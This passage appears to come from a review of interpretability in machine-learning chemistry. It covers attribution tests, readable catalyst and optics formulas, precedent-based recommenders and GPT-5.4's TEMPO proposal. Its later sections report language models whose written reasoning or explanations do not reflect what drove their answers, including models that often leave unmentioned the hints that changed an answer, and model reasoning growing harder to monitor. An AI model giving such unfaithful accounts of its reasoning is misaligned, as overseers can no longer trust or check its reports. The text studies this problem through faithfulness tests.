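Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed the doubt by setting the weights of 14 graph networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one particular group of atoms. They checked each network on more than five million molecules without its group and found no errors. If an explanation of one of these networks highlights the wrong atoms, the error is therefore in the explanation.

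They gave each network two alternative final steps that always lead to the same verdict. One takes the highest value at any atom, and the other uses a product, much like the formula in the chlorine example. With the product, plain gradients vanish for the reason given in that example, and the methods based on them fail. Integrated gradients did much better with the product, ranking the relevant atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 networks, against 1 of 14 with the highest value. The explanation therefore depended heavily on an arithmetic detail that doesn't affect any verdict.

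Even with the product, integrated gradients sometimes failed, in about 15 per cent of cases for one network. Matuszek and colleagues traced one error to a carbon atom that had no effect on the final prediction but received more credit than an atom that did. This happened because the formula counts how the output changes for the partial molecules along the path. When all the atoms were partly present and the network was close to its threshold, adding a little more of this carbon raised the output. The researchers then built a second version of another network, which made the same predictions but included some redundant calculations. On this version, integrated gradients spread credit over many irrelevant atoms.

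All the methods except one left molecules without the group completely unmarked, and the exception failed once in 140,000 cases. B-XAIC, by contrast, found false alarms. Some of those may have been partly faithful to the network, because a trained network can remain slightly sensitive to irrelevant atoms, while a hand-built one does not. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods, because it shows how an explanation can fail but not how often this happens in trained networks. Their networks also detect only groups without rings, which excludes the aromatic systems that many reactions depend on.

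Chemists working with real data have to rely on weaker tests. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* checks how often the fragment with the highest attribution belongs to a class that published studies already connect with the drug's target. The result depends on how the atoms' attributions are combined into a score for each fragment. Suppose one fragment has two atoms with attributions of +0.4 and −0.4, and another has ten atoms with +0.05 each. The second fragment ranks higher if the attributions are simply added (0 versus 0.5), but the first ranks higher if their signs are ignored (0.8 versus 0.5). The test also rewards agreement with what chemists already know, so a network that had detected a real but unpublished effect would score badly on it.

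## Models built so that their reasons can be read

A post hoc method has to reconstruct what a network did, and the WOMBAT tests showed how that can fail. A readable model makes reconstruction unnecessary only if its readable part determined which experiment was proposed, which was not the case in some well-known systems.

### A formula for a catalyst

Manufacturers make some propylene, a raw material for plastics, by removing hydrogen from propane over a platinum catalyst. Carbon builds up on the platinum, and the catalyst loses activity. To improve the yield or slow this loss, chemists add small amounts of other elements, called promoters. Industrial catalysts usually contain only one or two promoters, partly because chemists have had to tune them one at a time.

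The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not Just Faster but Smarter* (2026) announced a faster catalyst search, carried out with the chemical company BASF and published in ACS Catalysis. The researchers searched a space of more than 10¹³ possible promoter combinations and, in fewer than 50 experiments, found a catalyst better than the current industrial reference. They call the strategy "gray-box" because it also shows how each promoter affects the result and which promoters work better together than separately. According to the institute, traditional studies had missed these combined effects.

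The announcement doesn't give the model's equations, but an earlier study by the same group shows how chemists can read a model of this kind. Kunkel, Rüther and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Exploration of a Multi-Promoter Catalyst Composition Space with Limited Experiments*, tested iron, cobalt, gallium, manganese, potassium and calcium as promoters for the same reaction. They spread 35 catalysts across a space of 7,265 possible compositions, tested them eight at a time, and measured each one's propylene yield and how well that yield held up. They then fitted formulas of the form

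Y = Σ_i β_i X_i + Σ_ij β_ij X_i X_j

Here Y is the yield, X_i is the share of the surface layer made up of element i (platinum or a promoter), and the β values are fitted to the data. The second sum covers pairs of elements that interact. Each formula could include at most three pairs, and the researchers averaged the predictions of the ten most promising formulas. The average is still readable because it is a formula of the same form with more pairs.

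The equation's coefficients have to be read with care because the shares must add up to 1. In an invented example with three elements, Y = 30X_A + 20X_B + 10X_C, and the catalyst starts with equal shares of each. Raising C's share by 0.1 and lowering the other two by 0.05 each reduces the yield by 1.5 points, even though C's coefficient is positive. Raising B's share in the same way leaves the yield unchanged. Kunkel and colleagues therefore also calculated the effect of increasing one element's share while reducing the others to compensate.

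The formulas sorted the promoters into two groups. Gallium and manganese raised the yield but made the catalyst lose activity faster, while the other four did the opposite. No interaction between promoters overcame this trade-off. To check this, the researchers tested eight new compositions, which they chose because the formulas predicted they would lie along the limit of what was achievable. Some measurements differed significantly from the predictions, but the trade-off remained.

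The 2026 search found useful interactions where the 2024 study had found none, but the two results needn't conflict, since the later search covered a vastly larger space. A small experiment can only reveal interactions that the model includes. Ten promoters can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, far too many to estimate separately from 50 experiments, so researchers have to assume that most of them don't matter. When such a model shows no interaction, a chemist needs to know whether the researchers tested for one or left it out.

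### A formula with unnamed variables

The catalyst formula had inputs that chemists already understood. Desai, Addamane and colleagues (2025) designed *AutoSciLab* to also work out which variables belong in a formula. Their main test was in optics rather than chemistry. They aimed to steer incoherent light, the kind an LED gives off, as it leaves a finely structured semiconductor surface. Researchers control the direction of this light by shining a pattern of light onto the surface, but good patterns are hard to find.

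AutoSciLab begins with a neural network that compresses known patterns into a few numbers and can turn other numbers into new patterns. A Gaussian process searches these numbers for patterns that send more of the light in the desired direction. When the search is over, a second network compresses the patterns it tried into a fresh set of variables, and training pushes one of these to rise and fall with the pattern's local slope, which physicists already knew to be important. An *equation learner* then relates the variables to the result. This is a network whose units are simple functions such as squares, products and sines. The software repeatedly removes the connections that contribute least and retrains what remains, until the network is small enough to write out:

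D = 0.0467z₁² − 0.0265z₂² − 0.175z₁ − 0.0955z₁z₂ + 0.22z₂ + 2.707

D measures how much of the light goes in the desired direction. Anyone can calculate with this equation, but understanding it requires knowing what z₁ and z₂ represent. The variable z₁ correlates with the slope but does not equal it. Its effect on D also depends on z₂. Starting from z₁ = 0, a small increase in z₁ lowers D if z₂ is 0 and raises it if z₂ is −2.

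The equation also could not have been the reason for any of the experiments, because the Gaussian process had already chosen them using a different set of variables and the acquisition functions described earlier. Its description of the physics is indirect too. Desai and colleagues took the values of D for this analysis from a neural network that stood in for the noisy apparatus, so the equation describes the light only as far as that network is accurate.

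Desai and colleagues also tested AutoSciLab on known laws, including one that relates the magnetisation M of a simple model magnet to its temperature. The system found y = 1.01 sinh(1.96b) + 0.1b − 0.1, where b is the inverse of the temperature, which is close to the correct y = sinh(2b). But to make the equation easier to learn, the researchers had converted M to y = (1/(1 − M⁸))^¼, which undoes every part of the known law except sinh(2b). Only someone who already knew the law would have thought of that conversion. The researchers acknowledge that the system relies on people to supply the possible functions and the prior knowledge, and that it assumes both are right.

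### Extracting a principle during the search

Organic solar cells are thin and flexible, but their light-absorbing molecules tend to break down in light, and chemists didn't know why some lasted longer than others. A team led from the University of Illinois studied this problem by separating the search for molecules from the explanation of their stability. *Breaking open the AI black box, team finds key chemistry* describes the team's method, called *closed-loop transfer*. The article is the university's account of a study that Angello and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024.

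The first part is an ordinary optimisation loop. An algorithm proposed molecules, an automated system assembled them from chemical building blocks, and the researchers measured how long they survived in light. They made 30 new molecules in five rounds, some of them four times more stable than the starting point. Meanwhile, separate algorithms compared the molecules' chemical features with their stability to find which features predicted it. This led to the hypothesis that stability depends on what the university calls "a particular high-energy region".

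The researchers then tested the hypothesis on three light-harvesting molecules that all had this property, and showed that the right choice of solvent made them up to four times more stable. This is much better evidence than a close fit to the original 30 molecules. A pattern peculiar to the first data set would probably have failed this test, because the three molecules had different structures and the researchers changed the solvent instead of the structure. Still, three molecules is a small number, and a solvent can affect stability in more than one way.

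Nicholas Jackson, one of the team's leaders, said that they had turned the black box into a "transparent glass globe". That describes what they learned about the molecules better than it describes the algorithm. The hypothesis concerns the chemical mechanism, so a chemist who wanted to know why the optimiser proposed one molecule in the third round and not another would still need the acquisition scores. This trade-off suits many chemists, who care more about why molecules break down than about how software ranks them.

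### Hypotheses written down in advance

A group at the University of Glasgow has built the Oracle, a chemical system that, like the robot scientist Adam, works from explicit hypotheses (Mehr, Caramelli and Cronin, 2023, *Digitizing chemical discovery with a Bayesian explorer for interpreting reactivity data*). A chemist writes a theory of reactivity as a set of probabilities, which the software updates after every experiment.

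In their simplest theory, each compound has several abstract properties, each to a degree between 0 and 1, and each pair of properties has its own tendency to react. The probability that compounds a and b react because a has property I and b has property J is

P = M_aI × M_bJ × R_IJ

where M is the degree to which a compound has a property and R is the tendency of the two properties to react. If M is 0.9 for one compound and 0.8 for the other, and R is 0.95, the probability is about 0.68. The software starts with the chemist's initial beliefs about M and R. It then uses Bayes' theorem, which raises the probability of any values that made the observed results likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

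The properties have no names at first. In a simulated test, Mehr and colleagues gave the Oracle data on a few compounds that take part in the Diels–Alder reaction. It inferred that one of them, cyclopentadiene, differed from the others in having two properties that react with each other. Chemists call these two roles diene and dienophile, terms they had to invent to explain the reaction.

The real experiments used a robot with 20 flasks and a set of 11 compounds. Before each reaction, the Oracle selected the combination whose outcome would most change its predictions for the reactions it hadn't tried yet. This reason for each selection is readable, and it is the actual rule the software used. Over 550 reactions, the system came across eight well-known named reactions, including the Suzuki, Heck and Buchwald–Hartwig reactions. It found the Suzuki reaction at step 24, having rated that outcome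 unlikely. When it later reached the Heck, Buchwald–Hartwig and Sonogashira reactions, it already rated their outcomes as likely.

The Oracle could have anticipated the later reactions without chemical insight. All four reactions use palladium, and in this experiment they shared three of their four ingredients, so the Oracle may only have needed to learn that those three tend to react when another is added. For each mixture, the software recorded only whether new signals appeared in each of eight regions of a chromatogram, which shows the mixture's separated substances. The Heck and Buchwald–Hartwig reactions produced the same record, although they form different kinds of bond. Mehr and colleagues had also chosen the 11 compounds because they were known to take part in these reactions. They present the work as a validation, and it doesn't show how the Oracle would perform when the reactions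 aren't known in advance.

One advantage of an explicit theory is that researchers can replace it. Mehr and colleagues reinterpreted the same 550 results with a second theory, based on structural pieces of the molecules instead of abstract properties, and their software can compare rival theories by how well each accounts for the data. But somebody has to write the theories, which requires knowledge of probability as well as chemistry, and the calculations become difficult when a theory has many hidden properties.

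Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden use software to write hypotheses about yeast biology. The senior author of the work is Ross King, who built Adam. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes how the researchers assembled about 60,000 recorded relationships about yeast and searched them with *inductive logic programming*, which looks for explicit rules that cover many known facts. An invented example of such a rule is "if removing a gene lowers the level of an amino acid and makes the cell sensitive to a stress, then the amino acid protects against that stress". The search produced 735 logic programs. The researchers combined these with measurements of the small molecules inside yeast cells to produce 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids.

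Someone who asks why the laboratory tested arginine against lithium can look up the hypothesis and the rule it came from. The rule explains only part of the experiment, because people chose which hypotheses to pursue, limiting them to five amino acids, and a language model designed the experiments and wrote the robots' instructions. A complete explanation would cover all three, but only the rule can be read as a reason for the experiment.

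The laboratory also stores negative results, which provide a readable reason for not running an experiment. When the system proposed that proline protects yeast against formic acid, the database already held measurements of that combination from an earlier experiment that used proline as a control. Those measurements contradicted the hypothesis, so the system gave it a lower priority.

### Precedents as reasons

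Chemists often defend a choice of conditions by pointing to a similar reaction that worked. *HiRes*, the recommender from May 2026 mentioned earlier, works in much the same way. A neural network converts each of about 545,000 patent reactions into a list of numbers. For a new reaction, the most accurate version finds the 31 closest matches and predicts the catalyst, solvent and reagent by a weighted vote among them. Each match's weight is proportional to exp(s/0.07), where s is its similarity to the new reaction, so a match with a similarity of 0.95 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with 0.88.

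The 93 per cent accuracy for catalysts overstates how well HiRes predicts them, because the patent data list no catalyst for 87 per cent of the test reactions. A program that always answered "none" would therefore score 87 per cent. When a catalyst is listed, HiRes ranks it first 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy for reagents is 53 per cent overall and 45 per cent when a reagent is listed. For solvents, the two figures are almost the same because nearly every reaction has one.

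Precedents count as reasons if the chemist is asking why the system made its prediction. The votes are the whole calculation, so a list of all 31 precedents with their weights is a faithful explanation. Showing only the closest match could be misleading, because if it used dioxane and most of the others used toluene, the system could recommend toluene. Another version of HiRes averages the votes of ten precedents with a direct prediction from the network. If the precedents favour toluene by 60 to 40 and the network favours dioxane by 70 to 30, the average favours dioxane by 55 to 45, even though the precedents favour toluene.

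Even in the version that only counts votes, a neural network determines which reactions are similar. The chemist can see which precedents the system used but not why the network rated them as similar. A Gaussian process also relies on similarity, but it computes similarity using a kernel with a few length scales that the chemist can check.

A precedent is a weaker reason to expect the conditions to work in the flask. In one example from the HiRes researchers, the system was given a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling and retrieved a similar one that used a palladium catalyst and potassium carbonate in dioxane and water. They suggest that the chemist inspect this precedent and judge whether the catalyst suits the bulk of the new molecules. That is sensible advice, but the chemist has to rely on their own knowledge to make the judgement. The precedent shows that somebody used potassium carbonate, but not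 that potassium phosphate would have done worse or that anyone tried it.

The 31 votes may also not all be independent. If a company used a single procedure to make one of the long series of related compounds mentioned earlier, many of the votes could reflect one chemist's habit. The researchers found that retrieval worked almost as well when they excluded reactions with the same product, but they have not yet grouped reactions by patent family. A chemist can partly compensate by checking where the precedents come from.

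### Does readability cost accuracy?

A common argument is that a readable model has to be less accurate, because a model free to take any form can fit patterns that a short formula or a simple rule can't. HiRes provides the most direct comparison here, since it reports results for several methods on the same set of patent reactions. The table shows how often each method ranked the recorded answer first.

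| Method | Catalyst | Solvent | Reagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 87.0% | 15.6% | 26.1% |
| Most common answer for this type of reaction | 90.6% | 38.7% | 42.4% |
| Similar reactions, by a fixed structural checklist | 91.4% | 44.3% | 44.7% |
| Similar reactions, by a learned measure (HiRes) | 92.9% | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Best of three published models without precedents | 92.9% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

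HiRes does at least as well as the models that give no precedents, so showing precedents doesn't reduce accuracy on this task. But the similarity measure in HiRes remains unreadable, and the more readable methods are less accurate. The fixed checklist, which compares the pieces of structure that change during the reaction, is something a chemist could inspect, but it scores about 9 points lower than HiRes for solvents and 8 points lower for reagents. The simplest rule, "this type of reaction usually uses this solvent", scores almost 15 points lower. Some other published models have higher reported scores for solvents and reagents, but their developers used different data and merged some of the categories, so those figures aren't comparable.

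As with the other recommenders, these scores measure agreement with the record. A network that learned subtle habits of patent chemists would therefore score higher in this table without being any more useful in the laboratory.

In the catalyst study, the formulas were nearly as accurate as the measurements allowed. Their typical error for yield was 0.8 percentage points, and repeat measurements of the same catalyst differed by about 0.7. A more flexible model could have fitted the 35 catalysts more closely only by fitting the noise, so with so few data, restricting the model to a simple form can even help. Predicting new compositions was harder, especially at the edge of the range, where Kunkel and colleagues expected the simple form to fail. They didn't compare it with a neural network or a Gaussian process there, so we don't know whether a less readable model would have done better.

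The Buchwald–Hartwig data discussed earlier suggest that choosing a readable model sacrifices little accuracy. The random forest beat both baselines on unseen additives and linear regression did not, but the forest's advantage was slight. Results from the other systems in this section don't show whether readability reduces performance. Desai and colleagues showed that AutoSciLab's search needed far fewer experiments than an older search method, but neither search used the equation. The gray-box catalyst outperformed the industrial reference catalyst, but that result doesn't compare the gray-box model with an opaque one.

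The accuracy lost by using a readable model therefore seems to depend on how much data there is. A learned measure of similarity finds patterns in half a million reactions that a fixed one misses, but there is much less for it to find in data on 35 catalysts. Most laboratory campaigns are closer to the smaller size, so chemists have good reason to try a simple formula first and switch only if a more flexible model predicts new experiments better.

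### Testing a reason that can be read

A readable formula is easier to believe, whether or not it is right. The term "+12 points for potassium phosphate" would still be wrong about the chemistry if the fresh bottle of catalyst had caused the high yields. The danger increases when software searches a very large number of formulas. In *symbolic regression*, software combines measured properties by adding, multiplying, taking roots and so on, sometimes producing billions of candidates, and keeps those that fit best. Among a billion formulas with no connection to the chemistry, about 65 would by chance have a correlation stronger than 0.9 with the yields of twenty catalysts. The exact number is unreliable because real candidates are built from the same few properties and resemble one another, but a good fit after such a search is weak evidence. A chemist who sees only the best-fitting formula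 cannot tell how many others the software tried.

A formula also can't include the effect of something that never varied. In the first stages of their catalyst study, Kunkel and colleagues always covered the alumina support with about one full layer of platinum and promoters. The formulas fitted well, but the yields were disappointing, and no term in the formulas could explain why. A test of the bare support then showed that it converted some propane without any platinum. The researchers reasoned that a full layer was blocking this contribution. They made new catalysts from platinum, manganese and calcium alone, let the total coverage vary, and found that the whole trade-off shifted towards higher yields. The best of these catalysts came close to a reference modelled on the industrial one, which contains tin and potassium.

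The researchers could not have learned this by analyzing the original formulas, however readable they were. They did use the formulas to choose manganese and calcium, the most promising member of each group, so they had fewer new catalysts to make.

An explicit hypothesis is more useful at this stage if it predicts more than one result. In the Chalmers laboratory, the system predicted that adding glutamate would make yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine and that glutamate would build up inside the cells. The yeast did become more sensitive, but the glutamate didn't build up, so the system's explanation was probably wrong. The researchers discovered this only because they measured the cells' contents as well as their growth. A substance the cells make from glutamate may be responsible instead.

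The same laboratory predicted that glutamate would protect yeast against formic acid, but the results did not support the proposed mechanism. The researchers then fed the new measurements of the cells' contents into a regression model to rank substances that might account for resistance. One candidate was aminoadipate, which yeast uses to make lysine. This was only a statistical association until the system added aminoadipate to yeast exposed to formic acid, and growth improved by about 7 per cent for each extra millimole per litre. The Brighter Side of News reports that this was the first demonstration of the effect. The experiment is good evidence that aminoadipate helps the cells, but the growth measurements don't show how.

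## Reasons written by language models

A language model can give a reason for any recommendation, in prose that a chemist can read without knowing statistics. As with formulas and precedents, the reason explains the recommendation only if it helped determine what the model recommended. This is unusually hard to check for a language model because the same procedure produces both the recommendation and the reason.

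### One procedure for the proposal and its justification

A language model writes text one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to give every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose x is a chemist's request, r is the reasoning trace the model writes first, a is the experiment it proposes, and e is an explanation it adds afterwards. The probability of the whole output is

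p(r, a, e | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | x, r) · p(e | x, r, a)

In the second factor, the proposal depends on both the request and the reasoning trace, so the model can base the proposal almost entirely on the request. The third factor covers the explanation, which the model writes after the proposal and can base on it. The explanation therefore can't have influenced the proposal, and it only has to be a likely continuation of the text before it.

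A language model asked to choose a base for the chemist's Suzuki–Miyaura coupling might propose potassium phosphate and add that phosphate is strong enough to activate the boron compound. It could give the same explanation even if it picked phosphate only because many procedures in its training text use it with dioxane and water.

A reasoning trace is a better candidate for the cause of a proposal than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes the trace before it answers. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, including GPT-5.4, to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. If this training scores only the final answer, it favours whatever text leads to high-scoring answers, even if a reader would misunderstand how the text helped.

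### How TEMPO got into the plan

The most fully documented example of a language model's reasons for a chemical experiment comes from OpenAI and Molecule.one, a company with an automated high-throughput laboratory. They worked on Chan–Lam coupling, in which copper joins a carbon ring from a boronic acid to a nitrogen atom in another molecule. Forming the bond leaves the copper inactive, and an oxidant, usually oxygen from the air, has to regenerate it. The reaction works poorly with primary sulfonamides, nitrogen compounds common in medicines. They found that TEMPO, a mild oxidant, improves the yield.

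In OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), scientists wrote prompts asking GPT-5.4 whether a given general strategy could improve a given class of reaction. The system generated thousands of proposals, and GPT-5.4 also ranked them by criteria such as tractability and novelty. Chemists read the highest-ranked proposals and chose four to test. Maria, Molecule.one's AI system, turned the chosen plans into laboratory instructions and ran the reactions. OpenAI reports that experiments supported two of the three proposals that didn't involve TEMPO and disproved the third.

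OpenAI has also published an account of the model's reasoning, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*. The account has three phases. Between phases, chemists reviewed the best proposals and gave new instructions.

The first phase began with a search for a greener solvent and did not involve TEMPO. The model then considered boric acid, a by-product that might stabilise the copper. It first planned to test ordinary amines, but methods without added base already existed for those, so it turned to primary sulfonamides. A recent study had found only nineteen earlier examples of their use in this reaction. The phase ended with a plan to combine boric acid with fluoride salts.

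The chemists then told the model to keep the starting materials and explore different reaction conditions. In the second phase it considered ligands, copper salts, oxidants, compounds that bind boron, and pairs of positive and negative ions. TEMPO first appeared in this phase, in a plan to compare ligands and oxidants that described it as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". It appeared in two later plans but not in the last plan of the phase, which would have tested six other oxidants, including N-methylmorpholine N-oxide (NMO), benzoquinone and hydrogen peroxide.

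For the third phase, the chemists asked for small improvements to this plan. The model replaced hydrogen peroxide, which can give off gas, and Oxone, which adds a lot of salt, with an organic peroxide and TEMPO. TEMPO was one of ten conditions in the final plan, included because either of two results would be informative. It might be helping air to regenerate the copper if it improved the reaction, or trapping radicals or inhibiting the catalyst if it slowed the reaction and reduced the side products.

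### What the laboratory ran

The experiments differed considerably from the last plan in the trace. *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* (Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues) describes two rounds totaling 10,080 reactions. Its supporting information lists the conditions, with copper in mol%, the number of copper atoms per hundred molecules of sulfonamide.

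| | Last plan in the trace | First round in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Boronic acids × sulfonamides | 50 × 10 | 8 × 12 |
| Conditions for each pair | 10 | 53 |
| Copper with an added oxidant | 1 mol% | 10, 20 or 40 mol% |
| Main solvents | DMSO and water | DMA, usually with dioxane or diglyme |
| Number of added oxidants | 6 | 10 |

The ten oxidants included the two that the model had dropped. OpenAI says that the human corrections were slight and that the largest was removing DMSO. It also says that Maria generated the experimental grids from the proposal, so some of the other differences may have come from Maria. The published trace does not include Maria's reasoning.

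In the first round, with 10 mol% copper and no added oxidant, the mean yield was 12.2 per cent, and 9.9 per cent of reactions yielded more than 30 per cent. With one molecule of TEMPO for each molecule of sulfonamide, the mean was 19.6 per cent, and 26.6 per cent of reactions yielded more than 30 per cent. These figures are for the best conditions with and without TEMPO at that copper level, so the base and solvent also differed.

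The second round varied the amount of TEMPO, the copper, the base, the solvent and the temperature. The best combination used two molecules of TEMPO per sulfonamide molecule and 20 mol% copper. Compared with the same copper level and no oxidant, it raised the mean yield from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent and the share of reactions yielding more than 30 per cent from 15.6 to 37.5 per cent. OpenAI reports improvements for 88 per cent of the boronic acids (seven of eight) and 83 per cent of the sulfonamides (ten of twelve).

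Chemists then repeated the comparison by hand on 14 pairs at a larger scale. TEMPO increased the yield in 11 pairs and more than doubled it in eight. In one pair the yield rose from 36 to 99 per cent, while in another it fell from 49 to 42 per cent. Nine of the pairs used boronic acids that had not been in the screens, so the effect isn't limited to the few that were screened.

This is good evidence that TEMPO helps but much weaker evidence for the model's reasoning. The trace's main hypothesis was that at very low copper levels, air regenerates the copper too slowly, and that NMO or benzoquinone would fix this. In the laboratory, NMO gave about the same mean yield as no oxidant, and benzoquinone lowered it substantially. This wasn't a fair test, because the hypothesis concerned 1 mol% copper or less, while the first round used at least ten times as much and the second went no lower than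 2.5 mol%.

The explanation that Rzymkowski and colleagues now favour is also different. They suggest that TEMPO may protect the boronic acid, which can break down before it reacts with the sulfonamide. TEMPO reduced the products of that breakdown from 37.3 to 30.2 per cent, but they want further experiments to confirm the explanation. The model's plan gave one interpretation for an improvement and another for a slower reaction with fewer side products. The laboratory found an improvement with fewer side products, which neither interpretation fully covered.

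### Different accounts of the reason

People involved in the project describe the choice of TEMPO differently. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.4 suggested that mild oxidants, including TEMPO, could improve the reaction. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, made a stronger claim to R&D World, that the model hypothesised that "TEMPO-like mild oxidants" would help with both yield and side products. Rzymkowski and colleagues call TEMPO a promising candidate because it is mild, keeps well and is known to affect how copper gains and loses electrons.

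Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, gives a different account in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. He writes that the system was "initially doubtful" that TEMPO would help and included it to learn about the mechanism, not to raise the yield.

The trace supports Jastrzębski's version. OpenAI's version is accurate for mild oxidants as a group, since the model did predict that some of them would help, but it overstates how strongly the model predicted that TEMPO would. Byrski's version overstates this even more. The preprint's reason for trying TEMPO may be chemically sound, but people wrote the manuscript after seeing the results, so that reason isn't evidence of what the model was doing months earlier.

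These accounts would lead a chemist to different conclusions about whether to trust the system's next proposal. If the model predicted that TEMPO would work, its predictions deserve some weight. If it included TEMPO as a probe and the screen happened to show a benefit, the success is due more to the size of the screen. Jastrzębski calls this "engineered serendipity" and thinks that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a lower priority and missed the discovery.

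OpenAI could test that counterfactual claim by giving GPT-5.4 the same prompts many times, with room for ten conditions in some runs and four in others, and counting how often TEMPO appeared in the final plan.

### What a rewritten trace can settle

The published trace is 9,574 words long, and OpenAI describes it as a rewritten summary. Nobody outside the project can compare it with the original, but it is still useful evidence of the model's doubts about TEMPO. The summary repeatedly describes TEMPO as ambiguous, even though it would have been easy, after a successful experiment, to make TEMPO look like a confident prediction.

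Readers can't tell from the summary what the rewriting left out. A short remark in the original, such as a vague reference to a paper on copper and TEMPO, might have mattered more than several paragraphs that survived. In one such paper, from their early work on the reaction, Patrick Lam and colleagues tried TEMPO, which only occasionally did better than oxygen. An older precedent with copper acetate and TEMPO appears in the trace without its authors' names. Jastrzębski thinks the model connected TEMPO's use in other oxidations with its role as a probe for radicals, but the model could also have started from that precedent, and the summary is consistent with both explanations.

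The summary also presents only one line of thought, although the system generated thousands of proposals. A chemist asking why this proposal reached the laboratory would need to know how GPT-5.4 scored it against the others. The summary doesn't give those scores, and its only information about the chemists' own choices is the gist of their instructions. OpenAI reports that the chemists found the idea surprising and interesting, and that human judgment may have been the deciding reason.

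The trace ends before the first reaction, so it doesn't cover GPT-5.4's reasoning when it later reanalysed the results and proposed the second round. That round led to the larger dose of TEMPO used for the headline figures. Outsiders also can't fully check the yields that guided the proposal, because the supporting information omits the estimation method on grounds of confidentiality and Byrski told R&D World that there was no plan to release the raw screening data.

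Even the complete original text of a model's reasoning would not show whether that reasoning determined the proposal. To find out, researchers have to change something and run the model again.

### Testing whether the reasoning mattered

Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking it a question, then asking again with an extra line that suggests a particular answer. For example, a chemist could ask the model to choose a base, then repeat the request with a note that a colleague prefers potassium carbonate. If the model switches to potassium carbonate and justifies it only by the chemistry, its explanation is unfaithful. The researchers know this because they added the note that caused the switch.

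In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test on multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newer model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

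A model that mentions every hint planted in its prompt could still leave out other influences, such as how often a solvent appears in its training text. Researchers can't test for that influence the same way, because they can't add or remove it by changing one line of the prompt.

In the other test, researchers stop the model partway through its reasoning, change a step, and let it continue from the altered text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts the outcomes into three types. In one of its examples, a woman has 5 apples and buys 3, and the researchers might change the written step so that she buys 7 and has 12. The model may continue with 12, which shows that it was using the written step. It may continue with 8, which suggests that the step made no difference. Or it may identify the error and correct it.

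The third outcome is the hardest to interpret. The model must have read the altered step to correct it, but it could also work out the answer from the original question, so the step wasn't essential. The study concluded that the role of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty. The steps might therefore matter for a hard chemical problem but have little effect on the answer to an easy one, even if they look equally careful in both cases.

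*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines this test with measurements of the model's internal numbers. It corrupts steps in bracket-matching, logic and arithmetic tasks to find where in the chain a step most influences the answer. The study includes only problems that the model originally got right, so that a failure to solve the task isn't mistaken for unfaithful reasoning. But this leaves out the cases a laboratory would most want to understand, where a convincing chain of reasoning leads to a bad experiment.

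Researchers could apply the same test to the TEMPO proposal if they had the original trace and access to GPT-5.4. They could delete the passage on how mediators regenerate copper, let the model finish the plan a hundred times, and compare how often TEMPO appeared with and without the passage. A single rerun would show little, because the model picks tokens partly at random and TEMPO might disappear by chance.

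### Chemical reasoning models

Written reasons are easier to check in chemistry because software can compare many of the statements in a trace, such as a claim that a molecule contains a ketone, with the molecule's structure. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) used such checks to study Chem-R, a language model trained to reason about chemical problems. Chem-R's traces contain claims about functional groups, such as ketones and amines, and draft structures written in SMILES.

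The study reports that a model can give the right molecule while describing its chemistry wrongly, which a test that scores only the final answer would miss. Chem-R's output got worse when the researchers altered the draft structures in its trace, but changed little when they altered the claims about functional groups. Removing the whole trace or replacing it with one from another problem also affected performance considerably.

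One interpretation in the study is that the model uses the trace as a "molecular scratchpad", a place to work on structures. If so, a chemist who skips the SMILES and reads only the sentences about functional groups, which look most like reasons, is reading the part of the trace that influences the answer least.

The result has another possible explanation. A draft structure already contains its functional groups, so the model could recover them from the draft after someone changed the claim. The claim would then look unimportant because it was redundant, as near-duplicate runs do in a Gaussian process. Changing the claim and the draft together, so that they agree with each other but not with the problem, would help separate the two explanations.

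Asking a model to reason more doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) used 5,000 reactions to test a model at three stages of its training, with eight attempts per reaction. It compared the model's accuracy with and without an instruction to commit to its first answer, consider alternatives or think more. None of the nine combinations of stage and instruction significantly improved accuracy, and six significantly reduced it, by at most 1.03 percentage points. Four of those reductions remained significant after a correction for running nine tests.

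Even when told to commit to its first answer, the model wrote an average of 432 to 451 tokens of reasoning, depending on the stage. The study suggests that a chemist gains little by asking such a model to think harder before it makes a recommendation. It measured accuracy, not faithfulness, so it doesn't show that the written reasoning was unnecessary.

A language model can also write its reasons in a form that software can check. MechSMILES is a notation that adds the movement of electrons to SMILES, so a model can write a reaction mechanism one step at a time. When hydroxide reacts with bromomethane, for example, a pair of electrons on the oxygen forms a bond to the carbon, and the electrons in the carbon–bromine bond leave with the bromine. Software can apply both movements and confirm that they give methanol and bromide. If the model wrote only the first movement, the carbon would have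 five bonds and the software could reject the step.

Checking the mechanism catches mistakes that are easy to miss in fluent prose. But several valid mechanisms often lead to the same product, so passing the check doesn't show which one happens in the flask. It also doesn't show that the mechanism influenced the choice of experiment, because a model could choose a base just because it usually does and then write a balanced mechanism for it.

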